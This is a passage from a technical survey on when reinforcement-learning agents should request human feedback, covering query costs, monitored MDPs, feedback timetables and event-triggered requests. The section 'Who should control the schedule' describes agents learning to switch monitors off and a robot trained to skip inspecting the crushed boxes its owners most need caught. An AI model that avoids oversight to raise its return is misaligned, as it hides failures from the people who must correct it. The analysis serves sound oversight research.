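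In simulated bandits lasting 10,000 rounds, with query costs of 2 and 50, the heuristic never quite beat the other methods, but its performance suffered less when the cost changed. Two of the other methods didn't account for the cost and sometimes did badly. In a separate test with six options and a query cost of 2, the heuristic did slightly better than a stopping time fixed in advance, and the choice of α mattered much less than the choice of stopping time.

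Tasks with several steps add another consideration, because some steps are unavoidable. If the robot must always leave its dock through the same corridor, a verdict on that stretch can't change any decision. Krueger and colleagues therefore tried a rule that sets a separate number of queries for each action in each state:

number of queries = k × (episodes left) × (value of knowing the reward) / c

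When *k* is 1, the rule allows spending up to the full value of knowing the reward perfectly. With a gain of 0.15 per episode, 1,000 episodes left and a price of 3 per query, it would allow 50 queries about a grip, even though one perfect verdict could settle the question.

Krueger and colleagues compared this rule with others in three small simulated worlds over 4,096 episodes. It did better where many steps were unavoidable. In a ten-step chain with a reward only at the end, it earned more reward than a method that simulates the rest of the run to choose one query limit for all actions, but its query costs were so high that it did worse overall. When queries in the chain were expensive, never querying did remarkably well. The researchers warn against treating these results as a rigorous ranking.

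### Planning over future beliefs

Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, return to the exact problem and look for a better approximation. They treat the agent's beliefs as part of its state, which makes the problem a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. Asking for a verdict is then an ordinary action that costs *c* and moves the agent to a state in which it knows more and can earn more reward.

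Standard exploration methods miss this benefit. An optimistic agent acts as if every uncertain reward were known to be as high as it plausibly could be. Thompson sampling draws one plausible world from the agent's beliefs and acts as if it were real. When rewards are treated as known, a query has a cost but no benefit, so neither method ever queries. Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action from experience, also fails because an action with a query always scores lower than the same action without one, so the agent learns not to query.

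Tree search avoids the problem by simulating what the agent could do with the answer:

1. Draw one possible world from the agent's current beliefs.
2. Simulate a series of actions in it, with and without queries, favouring those that look promising or that the search has seldom tried.
3. After each simulated query, subtract *c* and update the simulated beliefs.
4. Let a simpler learner finish the episode where the tree ends, and use the total return to update the estimates along the path.
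5. After many simulations, take the real action that has the highest estimate.

BAMCP, an existing algorithm of this type, hardly ever queried. Its simpler learner trained only on real observations, so it didn't use what a simulated query revealed, and queries looked worthless. The agent then made no queries, which left the learner with nothing to train on. Schulze and Evans's version, BAMCP++, trains the learner inside each simulation and gathers several simulated results before extending the tree.

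In a bandit with two options that succeeded 20% and 80% of the time and a query cost of 0.5, BAMCP did little better than choosing at random. With more than 15 rounds, BAMCP++ came close to the return from always choosing the best option, minus the cost of three queries. However, the planning takes a lot of computation. In a 15-round game, the agent still wrongly estimated after 100,000 simulations that its first query was not worth making.

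Schulze and Evans also compared BAMCP++ with a version of the mind-changing heuristic and with First-N, which queries each action in each state the first *N* times and never again. They used random five-state problems and two kinds of fork. In a late fork the only choice comes at the end, so queries about earlier steps are wasted. In an early fork it comes first, and every later reward matters. The average returns include these:

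| Problem | BAMCP++ | First-N | Mind-changing heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random problems | 60.2 | 55.7 | 48.5 |
| Late fork, four steps before the choice, 30 episodes | 28.2 | 26.1 | 25.1 |
| Same late fork, 50 episodes | 45.2 | 46.3 | 41.7 |
| Largest early fork, 50 episodes | 32.9 | 42.9 | 39.3 |

First-N won all four fork problems with 50 episodes. The search tree grows with the length of the run, but the number of simulations stayed at 200,000. A longer run also gives a simple rule more time to make up for wasteful queries. Schulze and Evans add that the test problems suited First-N, because no action had a reward so variable that it needed many more queries than the others. Tucker and colleagues note in their supplementary material that BAMCP++ needs far more computation than their own bandit algorithms.

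### When the agent must act to be seen

In active reinforcement learning, the agent can see any reward by accepting a penalty. In practice, whether an evaluator sees a fetch may depend on where the robot is, who is on shift or whether a camera is working. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a model that covers such cases. It adds a second process, the monitor, which has its own states, actions and rewards. The agent acts on the environment and the monitor at the same time. The monitor then shows the true reward or nothing, and its own reward is typically negative when monitoring is on. The agent tries to maximise the sum of both rewards, including those it never sees. Active reinforcement learning is the special case in which the monitor has one useful action, "ask".

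Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, use a corridor to show why optimism fails here too. The corridor has a small coin at the left end and a large one at the right, and the agent starts near the left. It sees a coin's value only if it has first pushed a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent starts with the same high estimate for both coins and walks to the nearer one. Because it hasn't pushed the button, it sees no reward and its estimate stays high, so it returns to the small coin in every episode. The best policy is to take the large coin without pushing the button, but to learn this the agent must first push it, knowing that it will be penalised.

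They separate exploration from reward. The agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state, including the monitor's states and actions, and picks the least-tried combination as a goal. It then divides the logarithm of the elapsed time by that combination's count. If the result exceeds a threshold, the agent heads for the goal. Otherwise it takes the action it estimates to be best. With natural logarithms and a threshold of 1, it would need to have tried each combination ten times by step 10,000 and 14 times by step one million, so exploration takes up a shrinking share of its time. The agent learns routes to its goals from a signal that marks its arrival and that no monitor can hide.

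Parisi and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds with five kinds of monitor. One randomly hid non-zero rewards half the time. To see rewards under the others, the agent had to ask, push a button, find whichever expert was available, or perform the right sequence of actions, each carrying a penalty. Across 100 runs per setting, only their method found the best policy in the vast majority of runs in every setting. Optimistic agents settled on poor policies even when rewards were only hidden at random.

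### Rewards that nobody can ever see

Trying everything equally often is wasteful, and it doesn't tell the agent how to value an action whose reward never appears. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) propose that the agent follow the minimax policy, which assumes that every permanently hidden reward is as low as it could be given everything the agent could ever observe. The agent may miss a high reward this way, but it avoids a very low one that no evidence can rule out.

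An agent that assumed the worst from the start would never look for rewards that are merely hard to see. Kazemipour and colleagues' agent therefore alternates between two kinds of episode. In "observe" episodes, it seeks out rewards it has not yet seen, guided by an upper bound on the chance of seeing them. After *n* failed attempts, the bound is 1 − exp(−β/n), where β sets the level of confidence. With β at 3, the bound is 26% after 10 failures and 3% after 100, so the agent gradually gives up. In "optimize" episodes, it is optimistic about rewards it has seen and assumes the minimum for the rest. In their experiments, the number of observe episodes grew only with the logarithm of the total number of episodes.

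In one test world, some cells carried a penalty of 10 that the agent could never see, even with monitoring on. The new algorithm learned to avoid those cells, reach the treasure and switch off the monitor, which reduced its reward by 0.2 per step. The algorithm of Parisi and colleagues kept visiting the penalty cells because nothing corrected its random initial estimates for them. Kazemipour and colleagues note that pessimistic initial estimates would eventually fix this. Across 48 benchmarks, the new algorithm did better in 43 and about equally well in the other five.

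When the monitor revealed rewards only 5% of the time, the agent still learned the right policy, but much more slowly. The bound on the number of poor decisions is inversely proportional to the smallest non-zero chance of seeing a reward, so it is about twenty times as large when that chance is 5% as when it is 100%. Telling the agent in advance how the monitor worked cut the steps needed by 30%.

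Assuming the worst can be needlessly strict, since a robot whose work evaluators approve in one aisle can reasonably work the same way in the next. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, tested this with a simulated plant-watering robot that saw rewards only in the left half of a room. With a neural network predicting the missing rewards, the robot watered plants about equally well on both sides. But when they put cacti only in the right half, the robot watered those too, incurring a penalty it could not see.

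A more cautious policy was optimised against the most pessimistic of ten reward models, drawn repeatedly from 500 that had been trained from different starting points. The ordinary policy watered one type of unfamiliar plant about four times per episode, more than any other unfamiliar type. The cautious policy watered that type about a fifth as often, and watered familiar plants slightly more than the ordinary policy did. This caution depends on the models disagreeing about unfamiliar cases, but models trained on the same data can share a mistake.

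### Who should control the schedule

The main objection to all these schemes is that an agent has a reason to avoid oversight if oversight lowers its return. In the button and penalty-cell worlds, the best policy leaves the monitor off. The watering robot could ask to see its reward at a penalty of 0.2 per step. With a learned reward model it soon stopped asking, while a version that counted unseen rewards as zero asked all the time, so the amount of oversight depended on how the learning algorithm handled unseen rewards.

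Those simulated agents were right to switch the monitor off, because the task never changed, the monitor never showed a false reward, and the researchers' score included the hidden rewards. A company, however, can't train a robot on losses that nobody has recorded. Suppose the scanner gives the robot 1 point per box, and the robot can choose to send a box through an inspection bay, which deducts 0.2 points and cancels the original point if the goods are crushed. An intact box then earns 0.8 points with inspection and 1 without, while a crushed box earns −0.2 with inspection and 1 without. Skipping inspection therefore gains the robot 0.2 points for an intact box and 1.2 for a crushed one, so training would most strongly discourage it from inspecting crushed boxes, the ones the company most needs to catch.

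In *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization* (Bellinger, Coles and colleagues, 2020), agents incurred a penalty for measuring their own state, and they similarly came to rely more on estimates as those improved. This did no harm, but the agents always received the true reward, so a bad estimate showed up as a lower score. When the reward itself is hidden, the agent may get no such warning.

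Overconfidence can keep an agent from requesting useful verdicts even when it has no incentive to hide anything. If the robot is 99% sure that grip B crushes goods, it expects a perfect verdict to gain it only 0.003 per fetch, so at a price of 3 it won't ask unless more than 1,000 fetches remain. If B's real chance of being safe is one half, it should ask whenever more than 20 remain. The more confident an agent is in a mistaken belief, the less it expects to gain from checking it. Owners who use the agent's confidence to schedule checks will make the same mistake.

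An agent that decides when to ask for feedback can direct its queries to the choices it is unsure of and avoid asking about steps it has to take anyway. How much this saves is uncertain. Tucker and colleagues found that an algorithm whose queries don't adapt to what it observes can match the best possible worst-case rate, and First-N beat a sophisticated planner on the longer fork problems. These results suggest that owners may not lose much by keeping control of the schedule, but they come from bandits and very small simulated worlds with automatic rewards, so they don't show that a preset schedule would do as well for a real robot.

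Owners can also use the agent's knowledge without letting it decide when to ask for a judgement. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates the policy that acts from a query policy that decides when to ask, and limits the total cost of queries with a budget. The warehouse company could let the robot flag doubtful grips, make its own estimate of what a judgement on each would be worth, and keep the price of judgements out of the robot's reward. With a fixed budget of 600, the company would use each judgement where it expected the most value. It should also reserve some judgements for fetches that the robot did not flag, because the robot will not flag mistakes when it is confident that it is right.

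## Fixed timetables: how many judgements, and when in training

If the owners keep control of the schedule, their simplest option is a fixed timetable, with sessions at set intervals and a set number of judgements in each. They still have to choose how many sessions to hold and whether to collect more of the judgements early or late in training.

### Uniform, decaying and increasing timetables

Lee and colleagues define three rules for the number of judgements in each session. A uniform timetable gives every session the same number. A decaying timetable makes the number roughly proportional to T/(t + T), where *t* is the number of steps the agent has taken so far and *T* is the length of one episode. An increasing timetable makes it roughly proportional to (T + t)/T. The owners then scale the numbers to add up to the budget.

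Suppose the warehouse company spreads its 600 judgements over ten sessions, one after every 900 fetches. Training continues for 1,000 fetches after the last session, so that session's judgements can still have an effect. To apply the rules to whole sessions, let *T* be the interval between sessions and count *t* from the first one. Session *k* then gets a share of the judgements proportional to 1/*k* under the decaying rule and to *k* under the increasing rule.

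| Timetable | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 5 | Session 10 | Fetches left after an average judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 5,050 |
| Decaying | 205 | 102 | 41 | 20 | 6,930 |
| Increasing | 11 | 22 | 55 | 109 | 3,700 |

The last column supports asking early, because a label can only improve the training that follows it. But the decaying timetable uses a third of the label budget on a robot that has made 900 attempts and may still drop most of its boxes. Those labels will contain little information about the difference between a good placement and a very good one, which the robot needs to learn later.

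### Early, late or even

Lee and colleagues compared the three rules on their walking and robot-arm tasks, using a perfect simulated teacher and the same total number of questions for each rule. The first session was twice the uniform size in the decaying timetable and half the uniform size in the increasing one, so both started closer to uniform than their counterparts in the table above. Neither brought a big gain in most tasks, and Lee and colleagues call both less effective than the uniform timetable.

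Two features of the test may have made the timing matter less. The learning algorithm, PEBBLE, first trains the agent without feedback to reach as many different states as it can. Its behaviour is therefore already varied by the first feedback session, whereas an agent that starts by moving at random gives evaluators little to tell apart. The test also used a perfect teacher, which can correctly rank two almost equally clumsy clips when people often cannot. With human evaluators, a large first session would probably give worse results.

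In simulated tests of their rating method, Kharyal and colleagues used feedback sessions of 10 or 20 ratings each, held close together early in training and further apart later. They say that early feedback gives the reward model some grounding, so its random starting values don't influence the agent for long, and that longer gaps later give the agent time to adapt to each new version of the reward model.

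The timetable's benefit was small. The researchers removed the timetable and their rule for choosing clips, separately and together, in three tasks. In two of the three, the method did about as well without either, and using both gave small but consistent improvements. Competing methods did about the same or worse when given the timetable.

One possible reason is that their early ratings carry more information than a comparison, which shows which of two clips is better but not by how much. In one walking task, the simulated rater at first sorted scores below 100 (out of 1,000) into eight classes, and later into only three. It could therefore report small differences between poor attempts when nearly all attempts were poor.

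The one test with a human evaluator favours spreading judgements out. In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue (2022) had one person compare an agent's attempts while it trained on two simulated tasks, a lunar landing and a maze with food and lava. The limit was about 600 comparisons, or roughly an hour of the person's time. In the first runs, the person made all of them during the first 100 episodes, after which Bewley and Lecue froze the reward model and let the agent continue training.

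The agent's score under the reward model stayed high, but its true performance gradually fell. In the landing task, the reward model gave high reward for being near the ground at any speed, so the agent crashed. For the second runs, Bewley and Lecue spread the same budget over a larger part of training. The person could then respond to the crashes, the reward model began to penalise fast descents, and the agent landed softly. True performance didn't decline in either task. The size of the effect is uncertain, however, because each setting had only one run and the person had already practised by the second.

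### How often to give feedback

Those experiments divided a fixed feedback budget. In *Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Harnack, Pivin-Bachler and Navarro-Guerrero (2022) instead varied how much feedback the agent got. Some earlier studies had found that more feedback is better, while others had recommended a moderate amount.

Harnack and colleagues simulated two robot arms, the small NAO and the industrial KUKA, with different numbers of moving joints. The agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a target zone and nothing otherwise. After each movement, a simulated teacher checked the agent with a fixed probability. If the movement had taken the hand further from the target, the agent undid it and tried another. They trained 20 agents at each of eleven probabilities from 0 to 99%, and tested them without the teacher.

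The table gives the change in failure rate, in percentage points, relative to agents that had no teacher. A negative number means fewer failures, and a dash means no statistically significant difference. "Early" compares failure rates at the moment when the fastest-learning group reached a set failure rate, between 5% and 50% depending on the arm. "Best" compares the lowest failure rates reached during training.

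| Arm | Early, checked 50% of the time | Early, checked 99% | Best, checked 50% | Best, checked 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAO, 2 joints | −9.9 | −6.2 | −4.0 | −4.2 |
| NAO, 4 joints | −36.9 | −40.4 | – | +3.2 |
| KUKA, 2 joints | – | +7.4 | −4.3 | −3.7 |
| KUKA, 4 joints | −25.8 | +22.7 | – | +2.1 |
| KUKA, 7 joints | −28.2 | +21.4 | −6.9 | −1.8 |

The best checking frequency differed between arms and changed during training. Almost constant checking helped the four-joint NAO arm a lot early on but slightly worsened its best result. It hurt the two-joint KUKA arm early and helped it later. Harnack and colleagues suggest that a teacher who blocks nearly every mistake makes the task too easy. The agent seldom gets into a bad position, so it doesn't learn to recover from one before the test, when it must act without the teacher.

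Harnack and colleagues therefore advise changing the checking rate as the agent's skill grows. They trained the two-joint KUKA arm without a teacher at first, then raised the checking rate to 50% at the 14th pass through the training set and 99% at the 18th. Failures rose briefly after the switches, but over the whole run the agents did better than those with a fixed rate. However, they had already tested every fixed rate on this arm, which an owner training a robot for the first time could not do.

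They offer a rule for choosing the starting frequency that needs no full training run. An untrained agent attempts the task with the teacher's help but without learning, and the rule is to choose a frequency at which it fails 78% to 95% as often as it does alone. They derived this range from the same five set-ups, so it still needs testing on others.

Only part of this applies to labels. A label trains a reward model and doesn't undo the robot's mistakes, so extra labels wouldn't keep the robot out of bad positions. The finding that the best rate can rise or fall as the agent improves does seem relevant, so a company can't assume that feedback should always taper off.

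*Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) uses human feedback only to guide exploration. People say which of two situations is closer to the goal, and a model trained on their answers picks promising places for the agent to explore from. The agent learns how to move by using records of its own attempts. A late or wrong answer can therefore slow the agent down, but does not directly change what it learns to do.

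In a simulated world of connected rooms, with simulated answers, they asked for feedback every 1, 15, 100 or 500 episodes. Frequent sessions took more labels in total but fewer training steps than infrequent ones. They recommend saving labels in a simulator, where attempts are easy to run, and asking more often with a real robot, where attempts are usually the bottleneck. Their own real robot used only about 130 labels in 20 hours of learning to pick up and place objects, after starting from five demonstrations.

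Long gaps between sessions worked because the model could apply old answers to new situations. When the agent explored only from places the simulated person had selected, two of four runs failed with 100 episodes between sessions, and three of four failed with 500.

These differences in method explain much of the disagreement between the studies. Timing matters most when the agent's early behaviour is a poor guide to its later behaviour and the labels define the reward, as in the landing task. It matters less when the agent explores widely before anyone judges it, or when feedback only speeds up the search. All these comparisons except the test by Bewley and Lecue used simulated evaluators, which don't tire or change their standards, so they can't show whether people would judge better early or late in training.

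### The hidden skew of a constant rate

Collecting judgements at a constant rate spreads them evenly over time but not over the agent's behaviour. Bewley and Lecue calculated the size of this effect for comparisons. Suppose the company records every ninth fetch up to fetch 9,000, which gives 1,000 recordings. Each time it adds a recording, it buys 0.6 comparisons on average, or 600 in all, and it draws each pair at random from the recordings made so far.

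After *n* recordings there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so each comparison has a chance of 2/(n(n − 1)) of using a particular pair. Nobody can judge a pair until the later of its two recordings exists. If that is recording number *m*, the expected number of comparisons for the pair is

0.6 × [2/(m(m − 1)) + 2/((m + 1)m) + … + 2/(1000 × 999)]

Because 1/(n(n − 1)) equals 1/(n − 1) − 1/n, nearly all the terms cancel, which leaves

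1.2 × [1/(m − 1) − 1/1000]

A pair whose later recording is the 11th is compared 0.119 times on average. If the later recording is the 101st, the average is 0.0108, one eleventh as much. Single recordings are skewed too, with the 100th appearing in 2.8 comparisons on average and the 900th in 0.13. As a result, the reward model learns mostly about the robot's early behaviour, even though the evaluators come at regular intervals.

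Bewley and Lecue correct this by holding a session after every *f* new recordings and requiring every pair to include at least one of the newest *f*. Each pair is then eligible in exactly one session. The number of eligible pairs grows as recordings accumulate, so the sessions have to grow too. With a budget of *K* comparisons and *N* recordings in all, session *b* gets

K × (f²(2b − 1) − f) / (N(N − 1))

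For the company, *K* is 600, *f* is 100 and *N* is 1,000. The ten sessions then have 6, 18, 30, 42, 54, 66, 78, 90, 102 and 114 comparisons. Every pair of recordings has the same expected number of comparisons, 0.0012, and every recording appears in 1.2 comparisons on average.

Even coverage leaves only a quarter of the budget for the first five sessions. If evaluators are wrong 15% of the time, the first session is worth about three perfect judgements. Bewley and Lecue use even coverage only as a neutral baseline, then favour pairs that look promising or uncertain.

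The company can also keep sessions of 60 and show only the newest 100 recordings each time. Each recording then still appears in 1.2 comparisons on average. But no evaluator compares an early fetch with a late one, so there is less data for scoring them on a common scale. Including a few comparisons between old and new recordings in each session would help.

### Many small sessions or a few large ones

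Each session has a fixed cost for booking and briefing the evaluators and retraining the reward model afterwards. If this equals the cost of ten judgements and comes out of the same budget, ten sessions leave money for 500 judgements and thirty leave money for 300.

With fewer sessions, the robot changes more between them, and the reward model falls further behind. Suppose that the resulting loss grows in proportion to the time since the last session. If the loss over the whole run would be *A* with one long interval, it falls to A/R with *R* equal intervals. With a set-up cost of *s* per session, the total cost is sR + A/R, which is lowest when

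R = √(A/s)

If *A* is worth 1,000 judgements and *s* is worth 10, the company should hold ten sessions. If *s* is four times as large, it should hold five. The company won't know *A* in advance, but a rough guess is good enough because the number of sessions grows only with the square root of *A*. If the guess is twice the true value, the company will hold about 40% too many sessions.

Large sessions can also waste judgements if the company picks all the questions at the start, because many may cover the same thing. In the connected-rooms task, Torne and colleagues tried 1, 5, 20 and 100 labels per session. The agent needed about the same number of training steps with 5, 20 or 100, and clearly more with 1. Five was enough because the labels only had to point the agent in a useful direction. A reward model for handling fragile goods would probably need more. The company can also split a large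 session into batches. Bewley and Lecue paused within sessions to update the reward model, so that later questions took account of earlier answers.

Small sessions make it harder to keep the same evaluators. If a different person comes each time, a change in the verdicts may reflect the new evaluator rather than the robot. Torne and colleagues found no harm from a changing crowd in a simulated kitchen task. The agent did better with 2,678 labels from 109 people than with 1,670 from four. But the larger group also gave 60% more labels, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of using more people. The evaluators also judged which situation was closer to a goal, which leaves less room for personal standards than judging whether a robot was careful enough.

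The company can check whether its sessions are too far apart by having the reward model predict each new verdict before training on it. If evaluators are wrong 15% of the time at random, even a perfect model would match only 85% of their verdicts. A fall in agreement from 80% in one session to 60% in the next would suggest that the robot had started behaving in ways the model couldn't assess accurately, or that the evaluators had changed their standards. With 60 judgements, the standard error is about 5 percentage points at 80% agreement. With ten, it is about 13 points, so a company that holds many small sessions has to pool several before it can detect such a fall.

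## Event-triggered requests: asking when a signal crosses a threshold

A fixed timetable schedules as many judgements in a week when the robot's behaviour hardly changes as in a week when it changes completely. An event-triggered request goes out only when a monitored quantity crosses a threshold. The idea comes from control engineering, the study of how to keep physical quantities such as speed or temperature near a target.

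### Why a threshold can beat a clock

Åström and Bernhardsson (1999), in *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems*, compared sampling at regular intervals with sampling only when a measurement crosses a threshold. In the simplest case, where a quantity drifts at random and each event resets it to zero, threshold sampling gives a third of the variance of periodic sampling at the same average rate.

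Suppose the warehouse robot's camera slips out of alignment at random. The variance of the error grows by 1 mm² per hour, and a correction brings the error back to zero. If a technician corrects the camera every four hours, the variance climbs from 0 to 4 mm² between visits and averages 2 mm².

Now suppose the technician comes whenever the error reaches 2 mm in either direction. A random drift of this speed takes *d*² hours on average to reach a distance of *d* mm, so the technician still comes every four hours on average. But the error now spends most of its time near zero. Its distribution is a triangle that peaks at zero and falls to nothing at 2 mm on either side, with a variance of *d*²/6, or 0.67 mm².

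The fixed schedule does worse because it doesn't depend on the size of the error. After four hours, the error is still below 1 mm in 38% of cases, so the visit achieves little. In another 32% it exceeds 2 mm, and the technician should have come earlier. *On minimum-variance event-triggered control* extends the result to noisy measurements and proves that, for a single drifting quantity, this kind of threshold rule is the best event-triggered rule for a given average rate.

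The advantage shrinks when one correction must cover several quantities. If *n* quantities drift independently at the same speed and the trigger monitors the sum of their squared errors, the variance falls by a factor of 1 + 2/*n*, which is 3 for one quantity, 2 for two and 1.2 for ten.

A larger obstacle for human feedback is that the threshold rule requires continuous measurement of the error. A sensor can measure the camera's alignment continuously at almost no cost, and the trigger reduces only the number of technician visits. In training, the relevant error is the gap between the reward and the judgments people would give, which the company can't measure without asking them. It has to monitor a substitute, such as the scanner's success rate, so the factor of three is a best case that assumes an ideal signal.

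Most papers on "event-triggered reinforcement learning" are about control systems rather than human feedback. In a networked control system, a trigger reduces how often the sensor reports or the controller sends commands (*Value of Information in Feedback Control*, 2018). For example, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in *Learning When to Act* to choose both an action and how long to hold it. On three simulated balancing and flying tasks, the policy went 1.45 to 3.51 times as long between updates as an established trigger rule. A conventional controller with a fixed interval equal to the policy's average lost control in all three. The policy saved controller updates, but a formula supplied the reward and nobody judged the behaviour, so the results don't show that a trigger would save labels.

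### Learning only when a prediction fails

Solowjow and Trimpe (2019), in *Event-triggered Learning*, come closer to the problem of scheduling judgements, because their trigger decides when to learn. They consider two devices on a network. One measures a physical process, and both use the same model to predict it. The measuring device sends a message only when the prediction is off by more than a set amount, so a good model keeps messages rare. A second trigger decides whether the model itself needs replacing:

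1. Use the model to simulate how long the gaps between messages should be.
2. Record the actual gaps.
3. Test whether the difference is too large to be chance.
4. If it is, collect data, learn a new model and give it to both devices. Otherwise, keep the old model.

For the test, they use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value. If *n* independent measurements all lie between 0 and *M*, then

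P(average differs from its expected value by more than κ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nκ²/M²)

The designer chooses an acceptable probability of false alarms and solves for the threshold κ. Solowjow and Trimpe also derive a trigger that compares the whole distribution of gaps. It can detect a change in which very short and very long gaps both become more common while the average gap stays the same.

Continuous learning takes computation and can require the system to depart from its normal behaviour. It can also make the model less accurate. Schlor, Solowjow and Trimpe (2022), in *Parameter Filter-based Event-triggered Learning*, point out that a well-controlled system barely moves, so its data are mostly noise, and a model that keeps updating on noise can become less accurate. After an alarm, their method therefore first moves the system deliberately to produce informative data, and replaces the model only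 when the new estimate is precise enough.

The same separation makes sense for human feedback. An alarm should start a session of judgements, and the reward model should change only after enough judgements have come in, because a single judgement is weak evidence when evaluators are wrong 15% of the time.

Schlüter, Solowjow and Trimpe (2019), in *Event-triggered Learning for Linear Quadratic Control*, monitor the system's running cost instead of its messages. They derive a threshold that accounts for the dependence between successive costs. The theory in all three papers covers linear systems with Gaussian noise, where one can calculate from the model exactly how the monitored quantity should behave. No such calculation exists for a neural network during training, so the warehouse company would have to predict its robot's success rate from the recent record.

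### Setting the threshold

Suppose the company divides its 10,000 fetches into 200 windows of 50 and raises an alarm when the scanner's success rate in a window is at least 20 percentage points below the expected rate. Only drops count, so the factor of 2 in Hoeffding's inequality disappears. If nothing has changed, the chance of an alarm in one window is at most

exp(−2 × 50 × 0.20²) = exp(−4) ≈ 1.8%

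Over 200 windows, that allows at most 3.7 false alarms on average. If each alarm requests 40 judgements, false alarms could take up to about 150 of the 600. To keep the expected number of false alarms to *F* in *W* windows of *n* fetches, the company needs a threshold of

√(ln(W/F) / 2n)

For at most one false alarm in the whole run, this gives 23 points.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any success rate, so its bound is conservative. If the robot's true success rate is 80%, the exact binomial chance of a false alarm is about 0.1% per window, or 0.2 expected false alarms over the run. The table shows how quickly the same alarm would detect a drop from 80%.

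| New success rate | Chance of an alarm in each window | Average wait for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 8.5% | 590 fetches |
| 60% | 55% | 90 fetches |
| 50% | 94% | 53 fetches |

Larger windows detect small changes better. With 50 windows of 200 fetches, a threshold of 10 points keeps the same bound of 1.8% per window but allows only 0.9 false alarms over the run. A fall to 70% would then trigger an alarm after about 400 fetches on average. But an alarm could come only at the end of a 200-fetch window, so the company would find out about a collapse later than with smaller windows.

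The real false-alarm rate can be much higher than calculated because the calculation assumes the expected success rate is known. If the company uses the previous window as its estimate, that estimate is as noisy as the new measurement, and the bound rises to 13.5% per window, or 27 false alarms over the run. Averaging the previous ten windows lowers the bound to 2.6%, but the average lags behind a robot that is improving, so a drop looks smaller than it is.

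The calculation also assumes that fetches succeed or fail independently. If they come in batches of five from the same shelf, and all five succeed or fail together, a window holds only ten independent results and the bound is 45%. The company could count each batch as one result and lengthen its windows.

The system also needs a rule for handling repeated alarms. If the success rate falls to 50% and stays there for 1,000 fetches, nearly all 20 windows will raise an alarm. At 40 judgements per alarm, the system will request about 750 judgements, more than the whole budget. A cooldown is a period after each request in which the system ignores the trigger. With a cooldown of four windows, there can be at most four alarms in those 1,000 fetches, or 160 judgements. However, a different fault that appears in the 200 fetches after a request will not raise its own alarm during that time.

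### Asking when progress stalls

*Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* applies these ideas to human help with a method called SPARQ. SPARQ tracks a measure of progress, such as the average return per episode or the distance to the goal. It requests help if progress has worsened by more than a set amount or has not improved for a set number of steps (the patience), as long as some budget remains and the cooldown has ended. The helper then chooses the robot's next action and gives corrective feedback, which the system adds to the reward.

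As a rule of thumb, the paper suggests setting patience to one to two times the length of a typical episode and the threshold for worsening at the 5th to 10th percentile of the declines seen early in training. It also suggests that the owner adjust the cooldown until the average request rate fits the budget.

In the test, a simulated robot arm learned to pick up a cube over 50,000 steps, with a program standing in for the human helper. The arm succeeded 61% of the time without help and every time with it, whether help came at every step, at random steps, or when SPARQ's trigger fired. SPARQ used 13.2% of the query budget, about half the 26.6% that constant querying used. But random querying used only 12.6%, and its return after query penalties was slightly higher, at 196.6 against 192.4.

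The paper attributes this to the task being easy, since the arm needed to know only the cube's position and help was about equally useful at many moments. SPARQ reportedly learned faster than random querying and spread its requests more evenly, which would be easier on a human helper. Still, comparing it only with constant querying would have made the trigger look responsible for savings that came from asking less often. Tests of a trigger should therefore include a comparison with random requests at the same rate.

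SPARQ's rule also can't distinguish a robot that is stuck from one that has finished learning, because neither is improving. The paper reports some requests after the arm had mastered the task, and suggests stopping requests once the success rate stays above a set level. That would be risky in the warehouse, where a robot that crushes every box but still delivers it to the scanner has a perfect success rate.

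### Asking when no good action is known

Kessler Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues (2019), in *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping*, designed a trigger for teachers who have other work to do. In an earlier method, AMPS, the robot explores while a teacher watches and otherwise prefers actions that the teacher has already approved. Active AMPS also lets the robot call the teacher over, but only when no action in the current situation has more "good" marks than "bad" ones and a minimum number of actions has passed since the last request.

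In the first test of Active AMPS, a simulated robot sorted four cups into two boxes by colour, and a program gave the feedback. Over 100 episodes, Active AMPS used 18.7 pieces of feedback on average. A version that asked at regular intervals used 184.7 and learned more slowly, with an area under its learning curve about 10% smaller.

Twelve people then taught a real robot arm the same task while copying lists of words by hand at another desk. Each worked with three versions of the method for 12 robot actions apiece:

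| When people gave feedback | Actions that got feedback | Words copied |
|---|---|---|
| When they chose to (AMPS) | 5.8 | 77 |
| At regular intervals | 4.0 | 120 |
| When the robot asked (Active AMPS) | 3.0 | 136 |

People working with Active AMPS gave 48.5% less feedback and copied 77.5% more words than those who chose when to give feedback. Most of that gain came from not having to decide when to check on the robot, since the regular schedule achieved much of it too. Compared with the regular schedule, Active AMPS reduced feedback by a quarter and let people copy 13% more words. Participants found Active AMPS slightly less annoying than the alternatives, but the differences were not statistically significant.

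Kessler Faulkner and colleagues found no significant difference in learning. Twelve actions were probably too few to show one, because the robot had already practised for 47 actions and each version added only three to six pieces of feedback. The study is stronger evidence that a trigger saves people's time than that it helps a robot learn more from each judgement.

An evaluator who is wrong 15% of the time can end all requests about a situation with one mistaken "good". Requiring a lead of two "good" marks would make this much rarer, but would take at least one more judgement per situation. The rule also counts marks separately for every arrangement of the cups. A warehouse robot with a camera never sees exactly the same image twice, so without a way to recognise similar situations, it would ask whenever the minimum gap allowed.

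### Learning when to hand over control

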